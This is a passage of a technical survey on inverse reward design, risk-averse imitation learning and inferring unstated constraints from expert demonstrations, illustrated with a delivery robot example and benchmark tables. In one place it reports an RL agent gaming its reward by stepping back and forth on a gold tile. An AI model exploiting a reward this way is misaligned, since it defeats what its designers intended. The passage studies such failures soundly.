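Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, also plan for a range of possible rewards, but they start from a reward function that the designer has written. They treat it as evidence of what the designer wants, not as a definition. A designer usually checks that a reward produces good behaviour in the situations she has in mind, so they assume that the probability of her writing the weights $\tilde w$ when the true weights are $w^*$ is

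$$P(\tilde w\mid w^*)\ \propto\ \exp\big(\beta\, w^*\cdot\tilde\mu\big)$$

Here $\tilde\mu$ contains the feature expectations of the behaviour that $\tilde w$ produces in the training environment, and $\beta$ reflects how good the designer is at writing rewards. Bayes' rule then gives a probability for each possible $w^*$. If two rewards lead to the same behaviour in training, this evidence can't distinguish them, even if they assign different values to something that training never included.

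The test environment, Lavaland, is a grid where the designer wants a robot to reach a target quickly and stay off the grass. The training map has only dirt and grass on the way to the target, so the designer's reward leaves out lava, which covers 5% of the test map. A robot that optimises this reward as written may drive through the lava. The inverse reward design robot samples possible rewards and plans for the worst of them, so it goes around the lava.

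In another version, some cells register as the target on one sensor and as grass on the other. The literal robot can go to these cells by mistake, while the cautious one goes to a target that both sensors detect.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also tested a case where lava had no feature of its own. The robot received 50 raw measurements for each cell, and lava produced different readings from the familiar terrains. Some of the possible rewards penalised these readings, so the cautious robot still avoided the lava. Both robots did worse when a classifier first sorted each cell into dirt, grass or target. The literal robot went wrong more often because the classifier could mistake lava for the target. The cautious robot had a harder inference problem because the behaviour it reasoned from depended on the sorted terrain, which is not a weighted sum of the raw measurements. A hazard with no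 feature of its own can therefore still affect the plan if the raw measurements capture it. However, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that if the features were just colour values, probably no weighted sum of them would come close to the true reward.

The delivery company has a written reward, so it could use inverse reward design, but in the old building that reward sends the robot along route A. The robot would treat this as the behaviour the designer wanted and wrongly infer that the wet floor is acceptable. It would still be cautious about D, which the training environment did not include. The employee's recordings are better evidence here because she avoided the wet floor, whereas the designer never thought about it.

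The two methods also define the worst case differently. Huang and colleagues apply one reward function to the whole task. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried this too, but got more reliable results by taking the worst sampled reward separately at each step. Suppose one sampled reward subtracts 10 for red floors and another subtracts 10 for blue floors. A route with one red and one blue step loses 10 under either reward, but 20 if each step has its own worst case. Huang and colleagues suggest that choosing the worst case at each step may be too pessimistic. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues think it helped because they had a limited number of samples, and no single sample was likely to include the worst value for every terrain.

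They also found that worst-case planning depends on which feature values the designer treats as zero. Adding the same constant to a feature in every state does not change which policy has the highest average return, but it can change which has the best worst case. For example, if we measure the returns of the two routes above relative to the expert's, her route scores 0 under both rewards and the other scores −10 in the worst case, so maximin gives the same answer as apprenticeship learning. In Lavaland, setting zero at the average feature values from training worked best.

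"Inverse Reward Design" notes that its robot also avoids good surprises, and would stay away from an unfamiliar pot of gold just as it stays away from lava. The paper predicts that asking the designer follow-up questions will be essential.

### Less pessimistic ways to choose

In *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020) argue that the right amount of caution depends on the task. A self-driving car should treat an unknown object on the road as a hazard, but a robot vacuum cleaner risks much less when it encounters a new floor pattern. They warn that a car planning only for unlikely disasters might never merge onto a busy motorway.

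Their method, BROIL, starts with a probability for each possible reward and maximises

$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[J_R(\pi)\big]+(1-\lambda)\,\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha\big[J_R(\pi)\big]$$

The random reward $R$ follows those probabilities. $\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha$, the conditional value at risk, is the average return over the worst $1-\alpha$ share of cases. With $\lambda=1$ the learner considers only the average return over all cases, and with $\lambda=0$ it considers only $\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha$.

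Suppose there is a 5% chance that the new surface carries a 10-point penalty and a 95% chance that it carries none. Route D then returns 4.5 on average but −5 in the worst 5% of cases, while B always returns 4. With $\alpha=0.95$, the robot takes D only if $\lambda$ is above about 0.95. The designer can now choose how cautious to be, but someone still has to supply the 5% estimate, and the old recordings contain no evidence for it.

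Brown and colleagues tested BROIL on a small grid where the one demonstration stayed on white cells and avoided red ones, without showing how bad red was. An earlier maximin form of apprenticeship learning also avoided red, but it put so much weight on matching the expert's feature totals that its policy moved erratically and did not always finish quickly. BROIL had better average and worst-case returns than this method when both were measured relative to the expert. With returns measured this way, BROIL's policy avoided red completely at $\lambda=0$ and became more likely to take a shortcut through it as $\lambda$ rose.

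With absolute returns instead, even $\lambda=0$ led to a short cut through a red cell. Some of the possible rewards heavily penalised white cells too, so a longer route through white cells was also risky. *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2021) extends the method to continuous movements and unknown dynamics.

Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, prove that averaging over rewards with all weights between −1 and 1 treated as equally likely can favour some expert policies over others before any demonstrations arrive. They remove this bias by changing the range of rewards, then plan with the average of the rewards that fit the expert. If the expert always takes the same action in a given state, this average reward is 1 for repeating her action in a state she visited and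 0 for any other action there. Planning with it is close to imitation and gives no special warning about an unfamiliar surface.

Other recent work also plans for the worst case, but over a different set of rewards. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) considers every reward that has a given correlation with a written one and a fixed mean and spread under a reference policy. These conditions don't restrict the reward on surfaces the reference policy never visits, because a policy's averages don't depend on states it never enters. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) combines several imperfect experts, with a stated limit on how far each is from optimal. It proves that the rewards consistent with their behaviour can be close to those consistent with an ideal expert's, even if none of them is nearly ideal, as long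 as their behaviour covers enough of the alternatives.

Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, recommend calculating how much the learner could still lose. For planning in a new environment, they define this loss as the gap between the chosen policy and the best policy for the true reward. This changes the answer for route D. If $w_{\text{new}}$ can be anywhere from −10 to 10, staying on B could lose 11 points, because the new surface might be very good, while taking D could lose 9. Taking D on 55% of trips gives the smallest worst-case expected loss, 4.95 points per delivery.

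If the designer is sure that no surface is better than the corridor, the same calculation gives D on 10% of trips and a loss of at most 0.9. That loss may be acceptable if the robot risks getting its wheels dirty, but not if it risks falling down stairs. Lazzati and Metelli advise collecting more feedback when the remaining loss is too large, and here asking the employee one question about the new surface might be enough.

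## Inferring constraints from what the expert did not do

Route A returns 2 points more than route B, yet the employee has never taken it. If the reward function is right and she is good at her job, a constraint probably forbids A. Route C is also missing from the recordings, but she would gain nothing by taking it, so its absence doesn't suggest a constraint.

Constraint inference turns this reasoning into an algorithm. A designer who plans for the worst reward function also uses the expert's choice of B, but concludes only that a wet step loses at least 2 points. In constraint inference, the designer assumes that the reward function is correct apart from some unknown prohibition, and looks for that prohibition.

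### Shorter paths that the expert passed over

Chou and colleagues assume that the designer knows how the robot can move and what the expert is trying to minimise, such as the length of the path. If a demonstration is the shortest trajectory that obeys every rule, any shorter one between the same two points must break a rule. If it breaks none of the rules the designer knows about, such as the limits of the motors, then at least one state on it must be unsafe for a reason nobody has written down. The algorithm has four steps:

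1. Sample many shorter trajectories that the robot could physically follow. The sampler starts from one such trajectory, changes it by a random amount in a random direction that keeps it shorter than the demonstration, and repeats.
2. Divide the space into cells, each with an unknown value of 1 (unsafe) or 0 (safe).
3. Require the values along every demonstration to add up to 0, and the values along every shorter trajectory to add up to at least 1.
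4. Solve for the values with an integer program.

In the delivery robot's building, route A takes 4 steps and the expert's route, B, takes 6, so at least one cell that is on A but not on B must be unsafe. Route C is longer than B, so it adds no requirement.

A whole trajectory is weak evidence of which state is unsafe, because that state could be anywhere along it. Chou and colleagues therefore also vary short pieces of a demonstration while keeping the rest fixed. If moving a single point shortens the path, the point's new position must be unsafe.

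A five-by-five grid with a U-shaped unsafe region illustrates the gain from considering the shorter trajectories the expert did not take. At the start, about 33.6 million sets of unsafe cells are possible. After four demonstrations, knowing only that the visited cells are safe leaves 256 candidates, and adding the shorter trajectories leaves 3. These three differ on two cells. No further demonstration could show which set is correct, because every shorter path through one of the two cells also crosses another cell that might be what makes the path unsafe.

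Chou and colleagues prove a related limit. The method can identify states as certainly unsafe only in the outer layer of the unsafe region, no deeper than the agent can move in one step, because a trajectory that goes deeper has already crossed other unsafe states. When the expert minimises distance, straight demonstrations provide no information about constraints, since no shorter path exists. The method can infer a rule only if it made the expert give up an option she would otherwise have preferred. If the wet floor were on route C, the employee would avoid that route anyway, and her recordings would look the same with or without the rule.

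Human demonstrations are rarely the shortest possible. If the designer knows only that a demonstration is at most a fraction $\delta$ longer than the shortest permitted one, a trajectory counts as unsafe only if it is shorter than the demonstration's length divided by $1+\delta$. For the robot, A meets this condition if $\delta$ is less than 0.5.

In an experiment where people drove a simulated car around an obstacle, Chou and colleagues assigned each trajectory with a lower cost than the demonstration a probability of being unsafe. The probability was 1 for trajectories with less than 90% of the demonstration's cost, and fell to zero as the cost approached the demonstration's. As they expected, this experiment had the largest errors of any they ran, because some of the labels were wrong.

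### Which constraint makes the recordings most likely?

Several constraints usually fit the demonstrations, and Chou and colleagues leave it to the designer to say which are more plausible. Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, rank them by how probable each one makes the recordings. They use a model of behaviour that Brian Ziebart and colleagues introduced in 2008, in which the expert usually picks good trajectories but sometimes picks worse ones. Under a constraint $C$, the probability of a permitted trajectory $\xi$ with return $R(\xi)$ is

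$$P(\xi\mid C)=\frac{e^{\beta R(\xi)}}{Z(C)},\qquad Z(C)=\sum_{\xi'\ \text{permitted by}\ C}e^{\beta R(\xi')}$$

and a forbidden trajectory has probability zero. The number $\beta$ describes how reliably the expert chooses well. At $\beta=0$ she chooses at random, and as $\beta$ grows she makes fewer and fewer mistakes. Scobee and Sastry assume that the scale of the reward already accounts for it, which amounts to setting $\beta=1$.

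For $N$ independent demonstrations, the probabilities multiply:

$$P(\mathcal{D}\mid C)=\frac{1}{Z(C)^N}\prod_{i=1}^{N}e^{\beta R(\xi_i)}$$

The product on the right is the same for every constraint that permits all the demonstrations, so the most likely constraint is the one among them with the smallest $Z(C)$. This constraint removes as much probability as possible from trajectories the expert never took, without forbidding any she took.

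With the robot's three routes and $\beta=1$, the model gives these probabilities for a single trip:

| Forbidden routes | Probability of A | Probability of B | Probability of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.006 |
| A | 0 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| C | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0 |
| A and C | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Forbidding A makes each recorded trip eight times as likely, while forbidding only C makes almost no difference. But the recorded trips are most likely when both are forbidden. An unrestricted search always ends up banning every action the recordings don't contain, which leaves the robot copying the expert again.

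Scobee and Sastry avoid this by adding one constraint at a time, each on a single state, action or feature. At each step they pick the constraint that removes the most remaining probability. They stop when the next constraint would reduce the KL divergence from the recorded trajectories to the model's by less than a threshold. If every recorded trip follows B, this divergence is $-\log P(B)$. It starts at 2.13, falls to 0.05 once A is forbidden, and would fall to 0 if C were also forbidden. With their threshold of 0.1, the algorithm forbids A and stops.

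This result depends on $\beta$. At $\beta=0.5$, the model assigns mistakes a higher probability, so the absence of C is stronger evidence that C is forbidden. Forbidding C would reduce the divergence by 0.20, so the algorithm would forbid it. In this example, the algorithm wrongly forbids C for any $\beta$ below about 0.75.

Choosing constraints one at a time can miss the best combination. Two constraints chosen this way remove at least 75% as much probability as the best pair, and longer lists remove at least 63% as much as the best list of the same length.

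A ban on wet floors and a ban on one particular cell of route A rule out exactly the same trips, so we cannot tell from the recordings which ban is right. No trip in the old building could have crossed the new surface on route D, so the algorithm never forbids that surface, and a robot that follows the inferred list will take D.

### Tests on a grid and with sixteen volunteers

Scobee and Sastry first used a nine-by-nine grid where the agent had to travel from the bottom-left corner to the bottom-right but could not use certain cells, moves and types of terrain. From 100 simulated demonstrations, the algorithm identified a forbidden terrain, a forbidden move and several forbidden cells. It missed a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left, which had no visible effect because an agent heading right would hardly ever make that move.

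The share of false constraints fell with more demonstrations and rose with a lower stopping threshold. With fewer than ten demonstrations and a very low threshold, the model could match the demonstrations closely even though many of its constraints were wrong, so a close fit is poor evidence that the constraints are correct.

They then analysed recordings of 16 volunteers walking around an obstacle in the middle of a room, and divided the floor into cells one foot square. They estimated the reward function from recordings of people crossing the same space before the obstacle was there, so the reward already included any general preference for certain paths. The algorithm detected the obstacle. It marked only some of the obstacle's cells as constraints, though enough to make all of them unlikely to be visited, and it added three constraints where there was nothing to avoid.

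The probability formula is exact only when each action has a guaranteed outcome. Suppose the employee could buy a lottery ticket for 1 point, with a one-in-a-million chance of winning 20. The usual extension of the formula multiplies each trajectory's weight by the probability of its outcomes. Winning leaves her 19 points ahead, so that outcome has a weight of $e^{19}$ (about 178 million) divided by a million, or 178, compared with 1 for not buying. The model therefore predicts that she buys the ticket 99% of the time, and when she doesn't, it infers a rule against lottery tickets.

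Scobee and Sastry apply their method to problems with random outcomes only by assuming that chance has little effect on behaviour. According to the survey by Liu and colleagues, later methods account for chance by using *causal* entropy, which measures only the randomness in the expert's own choices.

### Learning the constraint with a neural network

Checking states and actions one at a time is impossible when they vary continuously. Anwar, Malik and colleagues (2021), in *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, replace the list of candidates with a neural network $\zeta_\theta(s,a)$, whose output is near 1 for permitted actions and near 0 for forbidden ones. A trajectory's score $\zeta_\theta(\tau)$ is the product of the outputs along it, so one forbidden step is enough to bring it close to 0. Training is a loop:

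1. Use a Lagrange multiplier to train a policy that maximises return while keeping the average of $1-\zeta_\theta(\tau)$ below a very small limit.
2. Sample trajectories from this policy.
3. Update the network to raise the scores of the expert's trajectories and lower the scores of the learner's.
4. Repeat until the learner behaves like the expert.

The update in step 3 follows from differentiating the logarithm of the same likelihood:

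$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}=\mathbb{E}_{\text{expert}}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\zeta_\theta(\tau)\big]-\mathbb{E}_{\text{learner}}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\zeta_\theta(\tau)\big]$$

If the learner and the expert follow the same trajectories equally often, the two terms cancel and the network stops changing.

In the first round, the robot's network permits everything and the robot mostly takes A. The employee's trips are all on B, so the update lowers the scores of steps on A. In the next round, the robot mostly takes B, and the two terms nearly cancel. But the model of behaviour includes random mistakes, so the robot still takes C on about one trip in twenty, and each of those trips pushes the network towards forbidding C. To counter this, Anwar and colleagues penalise the network for every trajectory it scores below 1.

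The robot has to travel along A before the network can learn to forbid it, so Anwar and colleagues train in a simulator. Retraining the policy after every update would be slow, so they reuse older trajectories with adjusted weights until the policy has changed too much.

The first test was a track where the agent earned 3 points for driving onto a gold tile. The designer wanted the agent to drive laps, but an ordinary learner stepped back and forth on one tile and earned more than the expert. In two other tests, a two-legged robot with 18 state variables and a four-legged one with 113 earned reward for distance. Both could move backwards more easily than forwards, and an invisible limit 3 units behind the start was meant to prevent this. The method matched the expert's performance on all three tasks.

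A comparison method based on generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) did too. It trains a classifier to distinguish the expert from the learner and adds the logarithm of the classifier's output to the reward. A plain classifier trained to separate the expert's trajectories from those of an unconstrained agent did much worse.

The difference between the first two methods appeared when Anwar and colleagues reused the constraints from the four-legged robot to train a simple moving point with a different reward and a copy of the robot with two disabled legs. Both agents reached expert-level performance with the constraints from the team's own method. With those from either comparison method, they committed no violations but earned less than agents that ignored the limit, even though those agents' episodes ended at the first violation. The comparison methods had evidently forbidden far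 too much. With the GAIL version, this had not been apparent while the agent only had to repeat what the expert did.

### Constraints that hold on average

A hard constraint cannot explain demonstrations that break it. If the recordings include the trainee's 50 trips along A, a ban on wet floors gives those trips zero probability, and the search rejects the ban. This happens even though the trainee took A on only 5% of trips, compared with the 88% predicted by the model without constraints. Scobee and Sastry acknowledge this weakness and suggest that future work relax the requirement that every demonstration obey the constraints.

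Gaurav, Rezaee and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Soft Constraints from Constrained Expert Demonstrations*, learn a cost function $c$ that the expert keeps below a threshold $d$ on average. They fix the threshold in advance, because multiplying both the cost and the threshold by the same number changes nothing. Their loop keeps a collection $\Pi$ of policies. It first finds the policy with the highest return that satisfies the current constraint and adds it to the collection. Then it changes the cost function by solving

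$$\max_{c}\ \min_{\pi\in\Pi}\ J_c(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_c(\pi_E)\le d$$

This maximizes the lowest cost of any policy in the collection while keeping the expert's cost within the limit. Policies that earn more reward than the expert therefore become infeasible one after another. Gaurav and colleagues prove that the loop ends with a policy that produces the same trajectories as the expert, provided no other policy has the same return as the expert.

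A cost of 1 per wet step and a threshold of 0.05 perfectly explain the trainee's recordings. But this constraint permits the trainee's lapses, so the robot's best policy is to take A on exactly 5% of trips, the maximum allowed.

Gaurav and colleagues tested a version that averages over the policies in the collection instead of looking for the minimum. This is easier to compute, but the proof no longer applies. Their version also gives more weight to trajectories unlike the expert's, because otherwise the algorithm pushes the cost of the same states up and down at once. They compared it with the method of Anwar and colleagues and with the GAIL version on two seven-by-seven grids and two cart-pole tasks. "Constraint error" is the mean squared difference between the true and learned constraints. "Behaviour gap" measures how differently the learner and the expert visit states and actions. All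 figures are averages over five training runs.

| Task | Measure | GAIL version | Anwar and colleagues | Gaurav and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid A | Constraint error | 0.31 | 0.11 | 0.08 |
| | Behaviour gap | 1.76 | 1.73 | 0.36 |
| Grid B | Constraint error | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.04 |
| | Behaviour gap | 1.29 | 2.15 | 1.26 |
| Cart-pole, move right | Constraint error | 0.12 | 0.21 | 0.02 |
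| | Behaviour gap | 1.80 | 12.32 | 1.63 |
| Cart-pole, stay in the middle | Constraint error | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| | Behaviour gap | 7.23 | 13.21 | 3.04 |

On Grid B, the GAIL version imitated the expert about as well as the new method, but its constraint error was six times as large. A designer who saw only the behaviour would have had no reason to prefer one constraint to the other.

The method of Anwar and colleagues did much worse here than in its original tests. Gaurav and colleagues suggest that this is because those tests used very simple constraints and because the method may need separate tuning for each constraint. They mostly kept its published settings, so the comparison may be somewhat unfair to it.

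### A probability for each constraint

All these methods return a single constraint, even when several fit the recordings almost equally well. A Bayesian method instead keeps a probability for each. Suppose the robot's designer initially considers the table's four possibilities equally likely, namely that no route is forbidden, only A is, only C is, or both are. After one recorded trip along B, the probability that A is forbidden is 89%, and the probability that C is forbidden is 51%. After ten trips, A is almost certainly forbidden, and the probability for C is 62%.

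After 100 trips, the probability that C is forbidden is 99%. This figure depends on the model's assumption that an employee who is allowed to use C will do so by mistake on 5% of trips. The real employee never makes that mistake, so her reliability counts as evidence for a second rule. With $\beta=3$, mistakes of this size have almost no probability in the model, and the probability that C is forbidden stays at about 50% after 100 trips. Extra data therefore helps only if the designer has a good idea of how careful the expert is.

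*Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2022) develops a Bayesian version for large problems. For each state and action, a network outputs a probability distribution over how permissible the action is. Training makes the demonstrations likely while keeping the distributions close to a prior, which replaces the penalty on the number of constraints. The learner must satisfy all the constraints it samples from these distributions, so it behaves more cautiously where permissibility is uncertain.

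### The 2022 benchmark

The same paper tested this method and three others on common tasks. Nobody knows the exact rules that human drivers follow, so Liu and colleagues added their own constraints, trained agents with access to them, and used those agents as the experts. By default, they discarded any demonstration that broke the constraint.

Five tasks were simulated robots that had to stay on one side of a line. In the other two, a car drove among traffic replayed from recordings of German motorways, in 3,041 short scenarios, and had to stay below 40 metres per second or at least 20 metres from other vehicles. The table gives the share of test runs in which the learner broke the true constraint:

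| Task | GAIL version | Classifier | Maximum entropy | Bayesian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah (two legs) | 0% | 47% | 40% | 0% |
| Ant (four legs) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 2% |
| Pendulum | 100% | 58% | 73% | 39% |
| Walker | 0% | 0% | 19% | 7% |
| Swimmer | 42% | 84% | 88% | 59% |
| Motorway, speed | 14% | 33% | 31% | 24% |
| Motorway, distance | 19% | 33% | 41% | 31% |

The maximum-entropy column shows the results for Anwar and colleagues' method. On the half-cheetah, with the same limit as in their experiment, the method broke the constraint in 40% of runs, which again suggests that the original results depend heavily on the setup.

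Averaged over the seven tasks, the Bayesian method broke the constraint in 23% of runs and the GAIL version in 25%. But the GAIL version's motorway policies drove badly. Their average rewards before any violation were −19 and −17, compared with −1 and 5 for the Bayesian method, and they left the road far more often than the other methods' policies. An agent that is too cautious about one danger can run into another. When Liu and colleagues tried a minimum gap of 60 metres, roughly the recommended two seconds at motorway speed, even an agent given the true constraint drove off the road to keep its distance. They settled on 20 metres partly because the agent could learn to keep to that limit.

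As the share of demonstrations that broke the constraint rose from 20% to 80%, learners violated the constraint more often and earned less reward. The maximum-entropy method performed best, though it too got much worse at 80%. A little random noise in the robots' movements reduced violations for some methods because it led to stricter constraints. When the car had to obey both the speed and distance limits, violation rates stayed about the same but the reward fell considerably.

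In the robot and motorway tests, Liu and colleagues judged constraints mainly by the behaviour they produced. To compare the constraints themselves, they used a seven-by-seven grid with four layouts of forbidden cells. Every method except the GAIL version learned a policy that closely matched the expert's, but the recovered constraints were still very different from the true ones. In most layouts, they forbade more cells than the true constraint. The maximum-entropy and Bayesian methods penalise large constraint sets to prevent this, but Liu and colleagues found that the penalties had little effect.

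The robot's route C suggests one possible explanation. The experts on the grid came from an algorithm that picks the best action in every state, so they made no random mistakes, but the maximum-entropy and Bayesian methods assume that experts do. Liu and colleagues did not test this explanation. A simpler one applies to every method. Once the learner matches the expert, forbidding more cells that neither visits does not change the learner's behaviour, so only the penalty discourages forbidding them.

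Later work has concentrated on other weaknesses, including demonstrations that cover only part of the environment. The survey by Liu and colleagues lists methods up to 2024 for this problem. Some estimate how confident the learner can be in a constraint, while others generate more data or use people's preferences between trajectories.

### Habit, ignorance and preference

All of these methods assume that an expert who accepts a lower return does so to obey a constraint. The expert might have other reasons.

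The reward function could be wrong. Suppose route A has a slow automatic door that holds the robot up for three steps. A's real return is then 3, less than B's 4, and the expert avoids A only because it is slow. If the designer's reward and model leave out the door, the algorithm will infer that A is prohibited. An error that makes B look better than A could instead hide a real rule.

She could also be following a habit. Perhaps A was closed for repairs when she started, or nobody told her that it exists. An employee who has never heard of A takes B every time, just as she would if A were forbidden. If the designer thinks beforehand that a rule is three times as likely as ignorance, it is still about three times as likely after a thousand trips. The likelihood formula does not account for this because it treats every trip as an independent decision. If A is permitted, the formula gives ten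 trips in a row along B a probability of about five in ten billion, which makes the evidence for a rule look overwhelming.

Assuming that the expert is near-optimal rules out the possibility that her choices were mistakes, but the designer usually has no independent way to check that assumption. Gaurav and colleagues expect that if the expert were suboptimal, their method would find some other constraint that makes her behaviour optimal. The designer would get no warning that the expert had made a mistake.

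In the volunteers' experiment, Scobee and Sastry had recordings of people in the same room without the obstacle, so they could see what changed when it appeared. The delivery company could do a similar check by recording the employee on days when the floor along route A is dry. If she takes A on those days, she knows about the route and isn't avoiding it out of habit, so the water is the likely reason she avoids it on other days. If she takes B even when the floor is dry, a ban on wet floors is probably the wrong explanation.

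Even this check can't distinguish a rule from a preference. She might count a wet step as a loss of 2.5 points, perhaps because she dislikes cleaning the wheels. Route A is then worth 3.5 to her and B is worth 4, so she takes B whenever the floor is wet, exactly as she would if wet floors were forbidden. The difference matters when the corridor is closed. She would take A, because 3.5 is more than C's 1, but a robot that has inferred a ban takes C, the outside route. If slipping could injure someone, the points lost on the detour are a minor drawback of treating her preference as a rule. If the only harm is dirty wheels, the robot needlessly gives up 2.5 points per delivery. Recordings of other tasks, in which she would lose more than 2 points by avoiding the wet floor, would help show whether she is following a rule or a preference.

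## Inferring constraints shared by several tasks

Besides delivering parcels, the employee steers the robot to a post box on the outdoor path and to a workshop. The quickest way to the workshop crosses a second wet patch and has a return of 7, while the dry way has a return of 2. She uses the outdoor path to reach the post box and always takes the dry way to the workshop.

These recordings rule out three explanations that the deliveries left open. The outdoor path is not forbidden, because she uses it. A ban on one particular cell of route A cannot explain her choices, since she avoids the other wet patch too. If she only counted a wet step as a loss of 2.5 points, she would cross the patch to the workshop, because 4.5 is more than 2.

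### Why one task leaves so many answers

With a single task, a constraint that forbids everything the expert didn't do always fits the demonstrations. *Uncertainty-Aware Constraint Learning for Adaptive Safe Motion Planning from Demonstrations* (2020) notes that infinitely many constraints can often explain the same demonstration. Its robot plans using the whole set of possible constraints and narrows the set as it moves. In *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026) give each action a value that combines expected reward with an estimate of how safe the state is, so the learner can balance safety against return.

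*Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* (Kim, Swamy and colleagues, 2023) attributes overly strict constraints to the randomness that training encourages in the learner. This randomness also pushed the delivery robot's network towards forbidding route C. Forbidding states the expert never visited does no harm until a new task requires the robot to enter one.

One remedy is to limit the shapes a constraint can take. *Learning Parametric Constraints in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2019) looks for a constraint of a given form that several tasks share. If the unsafe region is a box, for example, only its edges are unknown. The method then classifies states as unsafe if they lie inside every box that fits the data, and as safe if they lie outside every such box. *Learning Constraints from Locally-Optimal Demonstrations under Cost Function Uncertainty* (2020)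 also allows for some uncertainty about the expert's cost function. It searches for constraints and costs under which every demonstration is locally optimal, meaning that no small change to the path can lower its cost without breaking a constraint.

### A game between a learner and a constraint player

Kim and colleagues want a method that works with neural networks and ordinary reinforcement learning. For one task with a known reward, they look for the policy that solves

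$$\max_{\pi}\ J(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_c(\pi)\le J_c(\pi_E)\ \text{ for every } c\in\mathcal{F}$$

where $\mathcal{F}$ is a set of candidate cost functions that includes the true one. The learner must be at least as safe as the expert under every candidate, because nobody knows which one is right. If $\mathcal{F}$ contained every possible function, it would contain both $c$ and $-c$, and the only policies left would visit each state and action exactly as often as the expert. The method can improve on imitation only if the designer restricts the candidates.

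The multi-task version has one learner per task and a single constraint for all of them:

1. Discard every candidate that puts some expert's expected cost above zero. (Costs here can be negative, so zero is a real limit.)
2. For each task, use constrained reinforcement learning to find the policy with the highest return under the current constraint.
3. Add up how much each remaining candidate penalises the learners, over all tasks and all rounds so far, and subtract how much it penalises the experts. Choose the candidate with the largest difference, after a small correction that stops the choice from jumping about.
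4. Repeat from step 2.

In the delivery robot example, there are two candidate constraints, a ban on wet floors and a ban on the outdoor path. The employee's trips to the post box violate the ban on the outdoor path, so step 1 removes it. With no constraint yet, the learners cross the wet floor on deliveries and on trips to the workshop. The employee never does, so the constraint player chooses the ban on wet floors. In the next round, the learners take the same routes as the employee. The occasional mistaken trip along C no longer matters, because the candidate it would have supported has been removed.

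### What the game guarantees

In the single-task game, at least one round produces a constraint whose policy gets as much reward as the expert and exceeds her true cost by an amount that shrinks towards zero as the rounds continue. The expert only has to be safe, whereas most single-task methods require her to be optimal.

With several tasks, the guarantee covers the average over new tasks from the same source, and it depends on how many tasks the designer has recorded. Suppose there are 1,000 candidate constraints, and the designer wants to estimate the excess cost of each to within 10% of the largest total cost, with 95% confidence. The inequality in Kim and colleagues' proof then requires about 2,100 tasks.

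Identifying the true constraint everywhere is harder still. It requires as many distinct optimal experts as there are state-action pairs, and each must have given up some reward to obey the constraint. On a ten-by-ten grid with five actions, that is 500 experts. Kim and colleagues consider this goal too strong, since a learner only needs the inferred constraint to be correct where it has some reason to go.

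### Simulated ants and a maze

The experiments used a simulated four-legged robot, the "ant". There were two single-task tests. In one, the ant had to keep its speed below 0.75, and in the other it had to stay on one side of a diagonal line. The candidate constraints were linear functions of speed or position, so the class was small and included the true constraint. Twenty expert trajectories were enough for the learned constraint to converge to the true one.

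Kim and colleagues compared their method with that of Chou and colleagues, which infers constraints from shorter paths the expert passed over. The figures are averages over three training runs:

| Limit | Method | Error in the constraint | Return relative to the expert | Cost relative to the expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position | Kim and colleagues | 0.000 | +72 | −134 |
| Position | Chou and colleagues | 0.311 | −385 | +1,958 |
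| Speed | Kim and colleagues | 0.006 | +47 | +22 |
| Speed | Chou and colleagues | 0.246 | +28 | +135 |

Kim and colleagues changed the older method substantially for the comparison. Sampling whole trajectories is infeasible over more than 1,000 steps with 30 state variables, so they searched over policies instead and replaced the integer program with regression. The result was close to one round of their own method with different learner data. On the speed limit, their own method had an error of 0.249 after its first round, about the same as the older method, so much of its advantage there seems to come from repeating the game.

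Adding random noise to the expert's movements prevented the method from recovering the exact constraint, but the resulting policy still earned more reward than the noisy expert and was just as safe.

The multi-task test used a maze with ten goals, and experts demonstrated the way to each one. The ant could walk through the walls, but each step inside them incurred a constraint cost of 1. When trained on demonstrations for only one goal, the method inferred nonexistent walls that would have blocked more than half of the ten tasks. Learning a separate constraint for each task and then averaging them, or taking the strictest value in each cell, also failed. A single constraint trained on all ten tasks roughly reproduced the maze. The learners matched the experts' returns and violations within one round, though the learned constraint took longer to resemble the walls.

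All ten goals were in the training data, so the maze experiment did not directly test the constraint on a new task. The guarantee also requires far more than ten tasks. The result is still good evidence for training one constraint on all the data, because the separate constraints were trained on the same demonstrations.

### Constraints without rewards

The game needs the reward for each task, which the designer often doesn't have. Drivers at a junction want to go to different places and prefer different speeds, and nobody has written down what each one is trying to achieve. Without the reward, the designer can't tell which higher-reward options a driver passed up, and so can't infer constraints from what the driver did not do.

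In *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards*, Lindner, Chen and colleagues (2024) infer constraints from the demonstrations alone. Their method, convex constraint learning for reinforcement learning (CoCoRL), assumes that $k$ demonstrators obey the same limits on expected cost and that each cost is a weighted sum of known features. The expected cost of a policy $\pi$ is then $v\cdot\mu(\pi)$, where $v$ holds the unknown weights and $\mu(\pi)$ the policy's feature expectations.

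Take two policies that both meet the limit $d$. Toss a weighted coin before each trip, follow the first policy with probability $\lambda$, and otherwise follow the second. The cost of this mixture is

$$\lambda\, v\cdot\mu(\pi_1)+(1-\lambda)\, v\cdot\mu(\pi_2)\ \le\ \lambda d+(1-\lambda)d\ =\ d$$

The mixture meets the limit too, whatever $v$ and $d$ are. The same holds for any number of policies and limits, so every policy in the following set is safe:

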